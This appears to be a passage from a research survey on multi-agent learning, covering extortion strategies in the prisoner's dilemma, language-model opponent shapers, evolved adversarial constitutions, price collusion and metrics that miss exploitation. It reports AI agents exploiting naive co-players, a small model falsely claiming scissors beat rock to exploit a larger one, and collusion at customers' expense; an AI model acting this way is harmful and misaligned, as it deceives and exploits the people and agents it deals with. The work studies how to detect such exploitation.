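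The evolved mechanisms transferred well. On average, they ranked above the standard mechanism in 65% of the 50 training games, 62% of 19 held-out games and 70% of 360 newly generated games. Within each game, all the mechanisms used the same game-specific knowledge, so the advantage came from the mechanisms themselves. With knowledge from trained neural networks, the figure was only 53%, which is no clear advantage.

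Game-specific knowledge was sometimes a weakness. In games with hidden information, one evolved component guessed what the opponent held from its past moves. This raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21, because a worst-case opponent could take advantage of the guesses. Similarly, a convention learned with one partner can fail with a new one.

A similar division could help with social dilemmas. The general part might search for the joint behaviour with the highest total reward, follow it while the co-player does, and punish departures. The game-specific part would specify that behaviour and what counts as a departure. In the opening example, the same general part would produce steady cooperation when T is 5 and turn-taking when T is 8. Li and colleagues judged mechanisms by how well each player did for itself, not by how well the group did, so their results can't confirm that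 this would work.

### When a specialist is enough

Generality can reduce performance in a particular game, so a designer who knows that the game won't change may prefer a specialised method. Li and colleagues also tested their programs against specialised engines in ten classic games. At medium and high difficulty, the engines won nearly every game. Even at the easiest settings, the evolved programs scored at most 7% in chess and 10% in Go on a small board. A better search mechanism could not make up for the engines' much better game-specific knowledge.

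Jha and colleagues found a smaller trade-off in Overcooked. People scored more points with an agent specialised in the test kitchen than with one trained across many kitchens, though they preferred the general agent as a partner. Training the general agent for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved its results there with new partners but worsened them in unfamiliar kitchens. The researchers trained a separate copy for each kitchen, so a designer could keep the original for kitchens that none of the copies were trained in.

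Specialising a method to one task helps less when the general method is already good. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) reports separate searches for better learning algorithms on each of many single-agent tasks. On nine movement tasks, the median gain was 20% when the search began with a simple implementation of a standard algorithm, but 2.6% when it began with a stronger public one. Separate searches also found the same change, which made learning less sensitive to large errors, in 16 of 17 tasks with one algorithm and in all five with another. Because this change helps in so many tasks, it probably belongs in the general method.

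The choice between a specialist and a generalist also depends on how often the game will differ from the usual one. Suppose a share q of future games are turn-taking games and the rest are ordinary prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that always cooperates with its copy averages 3. One that always takes turns averages 2.5 + 1.5q. A general agent that can play both games might spend the first tenth of each game in mutual defection while it works out which game it is in, so its average over the whole game would be 2.8 + 0.9q. The general agent earns the most only if q is between about 0.22 and 0.5. Outside that range, one of the two specialists earns more, even though it plays some games wrongly.

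## When does a high score come from exploitation?

An agent can do well in many games and with many partners without being very cooperative, if it gets its co-players to cooperate and keeps most of the gains. The opponent shapers M-FOS and DUOS both did this to naive learners, leaving the learners with less reward than they would have got from permanent mutual defection. A search that scores agents on their own reward will favour such behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can do this with a memory of only one round.

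### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies they called extortionate. A player's surplus is its average reward minus the reward for mutual defection, which is 1 with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An extortioner with a factor of 3 ensures that its surplus is three times its co-player's, whatever the co-player does.

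The table shows one such strategy. C and D stand for cooperate and defect, and the extortioner's action comes first.

| Last round | Probability of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | Own surplus − 3 × co-player's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's probability of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Each entry is 1/26 of the entry to its right. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The last column then averages zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the co-player's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012)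 gives a general proof along these lines.

If the co-player always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. The changes from these two outcomes cancel when there are seven rounds of CC for every four of DC. The co-player then earns 3 in each of the seven rounds and 0 in each of the four, an average of about 1.91. The extortioner earns 3 in each of the seven and 5 in each of the four, an average of about 3.73, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

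A co-player that always defects earns only 1 in the long run, because the extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. Press and Dyson show that the co-player's best reply is to cooperate fully. They also simulated co-players that changed their strategies in small steps to raise their own rewards. Against an extortioner with a factor of 5, these co-players all ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59, while the extortioner earned 3.94. A larger factor can raise the extortioner's score to as much as 4.33, but it gives the co-player less reason to cooperate.

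In Press and Dyson's formulas, whether an adapting co-player gives in to extortion depends on the payoffs. They did not prove that every such co-player does. If the pair's total falls when only one player cooperates (T + S is less than 2P), a co-player that always defects lowers its own score by starting to cooperate. It may therefore never start, and the extortioner then gets nothing extra.

A search can find extortion even when no knowledge of it is built in. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS to maximize its own reward against a co-player that saw each new strategy in advance and chose a nearly perfect reply. M-FOS earned −0.71 a round, more than the −1 that mutual cooperation pays, and its strategy closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortion strategy.

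### When two extortioners meet

Two extortioners do badly against each other. If both use a factor of 3, each player's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they end up defecting and earn 1 each. In a search that scored strategies by self-play, this strategy would score no higher than always defecting.

For the same reason, extortion rarely lasts in a large population. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and lose their advantage. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that win-stay, lose-shift earns more than an extortioner with a factor of 3 once a population has more than four members. In their simulations, extortioners helped cooperation get started. They did as well as unconditional defectors, so they could replace the defectors by chance. More cooperative strategies then replaced the extortioners.

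*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that selection favours generous strategies over extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations. Generous strategies cooperate fully with each other, and when cooperation breaks down they accept a larger share of the loss than the co-player does. Simulated populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust of these strategies as expected by chance.

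This protection fails when extortioners do not have to meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living in them. When both evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, the hosts learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. Slow adaptation helped the hosts because it kept them from switching to constant defection. An extortioner whose co-player always cooperates could earn 5 a round by always defecting, but a co-player that was still learning would then stop cooperating. A company whose fixed agent dealt only with its customers' learning agents might have the same advantage.

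Self-play also does not reveal exploitation by an agent that adapts to its co-player. M-FOS, for example, cooperated with other M-FOS agents but exploited naive learners. A low self-play score, like that of two extortioners, is therefore a useful warning sign of exploitation only for agents that treat all co-players alike.

People are harder to extort than simple learners, at least when they may be facing another person. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) found that participants gave up some of their own earnings to punish extortioners, so extortion earned less than generosity. But *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more in long games when participants knew they were playing a computer.

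### Language models that shape their co-players

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether language models could exploit each other's learning in similar ways. They trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. In each round, each agent read the rules and the last round's actions, then replied with a single letter.

The naive learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other agent, the shaper, updated its weights only after five episodes and maximised its total reward over all five. It also observed how often each outcome had occurred since the first of those episodes, so it could detect changes in its co-player. After training, each pair played 100 games, with the following average rewards per round.

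| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T, R, P, S = 4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned more than an extortioner could, which is at most 3.67 with these payoffs by Press and Dyson's formula. Its co-player earned only 0.10 when it could have secured at least 1 by defecting, so the co-player's training had led it to a very poor reply. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the co-player kept cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

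The same method helped both players in the Stag Hunt, where a player has nothing to gain by deserting a cooperative partner. Two naive learners settled on the safe but poorer outcome in nine of ten runs, while every pair with a shaper reached the better one. In the last game in the table, the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. This removed the shaper's incentive to defect but not the co-player's, and both learned to cooperate.

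Training the shaper to maximise the sum of both players' rewards worked less well. In a single round, cooperating raises that sum whatever the co-player does, so the shaper should always cooperate and the co-player should defect. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that this objective made that outcome the equilibrium. An agent that maximises total reward can therefore be exploited.

They also varied how often the co-player initially cooperated (about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time) by changing the letters that stood for its actions. After training in the prisoner's dilemma, these co-players earned 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, respectively, and the shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99. The more cooperative co-players may have ended up slightly worse off, but the differences are within the margin of error. The effect on training was clearer, since shapers stopped cooperating sooner with co-players that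 were cooperative from the start. In Chicken, co-players that were initially more willing to swerve also earned slightly less, while in Matching Pennies the starting behaviour made no consistent difference.

These results show that the method works against several kinds of learner, but not that a single trained shaper does, because the researchers trained a new shaper for each co-player and retuned its settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, one setting, which limits how far an update can change the agent's behaviour, varied by a factor of 2,000 between experiments. The researchers also checked that the shaper's extra information wasn't enough by itself to produce these results. A naive learner that saw a similar tally of outcomes within each episode still ended in mutual defection.

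### Testing an agent against a trained opponent

An agent can also exploit a co-player that isn't learning. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then propose how many coins each should get. Both earn the most in the long run if they tell the truth and always give the coins to the agent that values them more.

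The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximise its own reward against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, accepted this.

Piche and colleagues then tried to train an agent that such an opponent couldn't exploit. Their method, Advantage Alignment, starts from each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. It replaces the agent's own advantage A with

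A + βγA′ × (discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

Here A′ is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The extra term encourages reciprocity by favouring actions that help the co-player when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the co-player when the agent has done badly.

The table compares average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents had trained for their own reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

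| Agent | Against its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained for total reward did best when playing each other and worst against greedy agents. Advantage Alignment agents earned somewhat less in self-play but lost little to greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues trained a new opponent against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the opponent learned to cooperate instead of exploiting them.

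The training itself was less reliable. Two of eight runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down under the same settings. A designer would probably have to retune the method for each model.

### Constitutions evolved against each other

An evolutionary search can lead one group to exploit another if the search target rewards exploitation. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) tested this by giving two groups separate constitutions. The Blue group began with cooperative rules and the Red group with rules for free-riding. A language model rewrote each group's constitution in turn for 30 generations.

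In the public goods game, three agents from each group play 20 rounds. They can pay into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and is then split equally among all six agents, so a contributor gets back only a quarter of each unit it pays in. Agents can also send messages or pay to punish each other.

Kumar and colleagues compared three targets for the search: a group's own score, its own score minus its opponent's, and 1 minus the opponent's score, which rewards only harm to the opponent. They used the score-difference target only in a second game, a grid world where the groups gather resources for separate projects and can attack each other.

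| Target | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | Public goods | Both groups reached about 0.78 |
| Own score | Grid world, Blue's rules fixed | Red built its own projects, and Blue stayed between 0.65 and 0.73 |
| Score difference | Grid world, Blue's rules fixed | Red trailed by 0.27 on average |
| Score difference | Grid world, both evolving | Average difference close to zero |
| Harm to Blue | Public goods | Blue averaged about 0.20 |
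| Harm to Blue | Grid world, Blue's rules fixed | Blue finished at 0.49 with two test games per candidate and about 0.18 with five |

In the public goods game, the score rises with use of the pool and falls with free-riding within a group. Red could therefore raise its score by contributing more, even if its members would have kept more money by free-riding. This may be why free-riders appear to learn to cooperate in the first row. Kumar and colleagues also credit Blue's punishment of free-riders, but this experiment can't separate the two effects.

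The harm target kept Blue's score low, but the search did not make Red more harmful in the public goods game. Blue scored 0.178 in the first generation and 0.202 in the last. Under Red's hand-written starting rules, its agents already never contributed, punished only Blue cooperators, and told each other whom to target. The exact scores are doubtful, because Red's reached 0.823 although the stated formula allows at most 0.8. Each main result comes from a single run.

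In the grid world, testing each candidate in only two games made scores noisy enough for productive rules to gradually return to Red's constitution, although the target gave no credit for them. Red remained harmful throughout when each candidate was tested in five games. Even then, the search found nothing as damaging as a 20-line program that hunted Blue agents and eliminated them all by turn eight.

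A score-difference target creates rivalry and doesn't reward mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, both give a difference of zero, while extortion with a factor of 3 gives 1.82. The harm target is worse, because it scores mutual defection higher than mutual cooperation.

### Cooperation at customers' expense

Red's agents cooperated with each other to hurt Blue. Cooperation can also harm people who aren't players, such as the customers of colluding sellers.

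In Carissimo and colleagues' pricing experiment, demand is 6 minus the price and production is free. Customers' benefit is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, which for this demand is half the square of the quantity sold.

| Price | Sellers' total profit | Customers' benefit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 3 (collusive) | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

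Collusion raises the sellers' profits by 4 and costs their customers 8. A search that measured welfare by the sellers' profits alone would select the collusive price. If it also counted customers' benefit, with more than half the weight it gave profits, it would select the competitive price. Whether the search has found cooperation or exploitation here depends on who counts as part of the group.

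Extortion and collusion can also occur together. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) studies firms that choose how much to produce. In one simulation with two firms, a fixed strategy that ties the firms' profits together drives an adapting rival to cooperate, which here means producing less and so raising prices. A firm could therefore extort its rival while both profit at their customers' expense.

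### What each measure misses

The table compares four strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The first column of scores is for self-play. In the other columns, the co-player has learned its best reply. Loss is the agent's self-play score minus its own reward against that co-player.

| Strategy | Self-play score | Own reward | Total reward | Worst-off player's reward | Loss to best reply |
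|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 1 | 3.73 | 5.64 | 1.91 | −2.73 |

An agent's own reward does not reveal what its co-player loses, so it ranks extortion first.

Tit-for-tat ranks first by total reward, but extortion comes close, and the total doesn't show how the players divide it. In the language-model experiment, the shaper and its co-player earned a combined 4.06 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2 for two naive learners. Measured by total reward, the shaper doubled the group's welfare, even though its co-player lost nine tenths of its reward.

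The worst-off player's reward would have shown that loss, but it can miss exploitation that leaves the victim better off than before. If a search starts from mutual defection, extortion raises the worst-off player's reward from 1 to 1.91, which looks like progress. The measure also doesn't record which player is worst off. In the Chicken experiment, every pair of naive learners settled on an outcome where one earned 3 and the other 1. The shaper always secured the 3 for itself, which left the worst-off player's reward almost unchanged. Averaging each player's reward over many runs before taking the minimum would hide even the inequality between naive learners, since both averaged 2.

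Loss to a best-responding opponent shows whether others can exploit the agent, but not whether the agent exploits them. An extortioner has a negative loss because a co-player's best reply makes the extortioner richer. An agent that always defects also passes this test. Piche and colleagues' agents, which resisted exploitation fairly well, took advantage of unconditional cooperators in another bargaining game, earning 134 while the cooperators earned about 103. An exploitable agent will also look safe if the opponent's training fails to find the best reply.

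An agent can score well in self-play even if other agents can exploit it or it exploits them. Unconditional cooperators get a perfect score because they never meet a defector, and M-FOS agents get a high score because they treat each other better than they treat naive learners.

A designer could also look for extortion directly. Applying its formal definition requires knowing all of a strategy's probabilities, which an observer rarely does. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for recognising extortionate play.

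None of the five measures detects harm to outsiders. Two sellers that kept prices high by playing tit-for-tat would do well on all of them, including loss to a best-responding rival. Agents that exploit a flaw in the simulator would also do well if the flaw raises everyone's recorded reward. To detect harm to customers, the designer has to include customers' losses in the score, even though customers never choose an action in the game.
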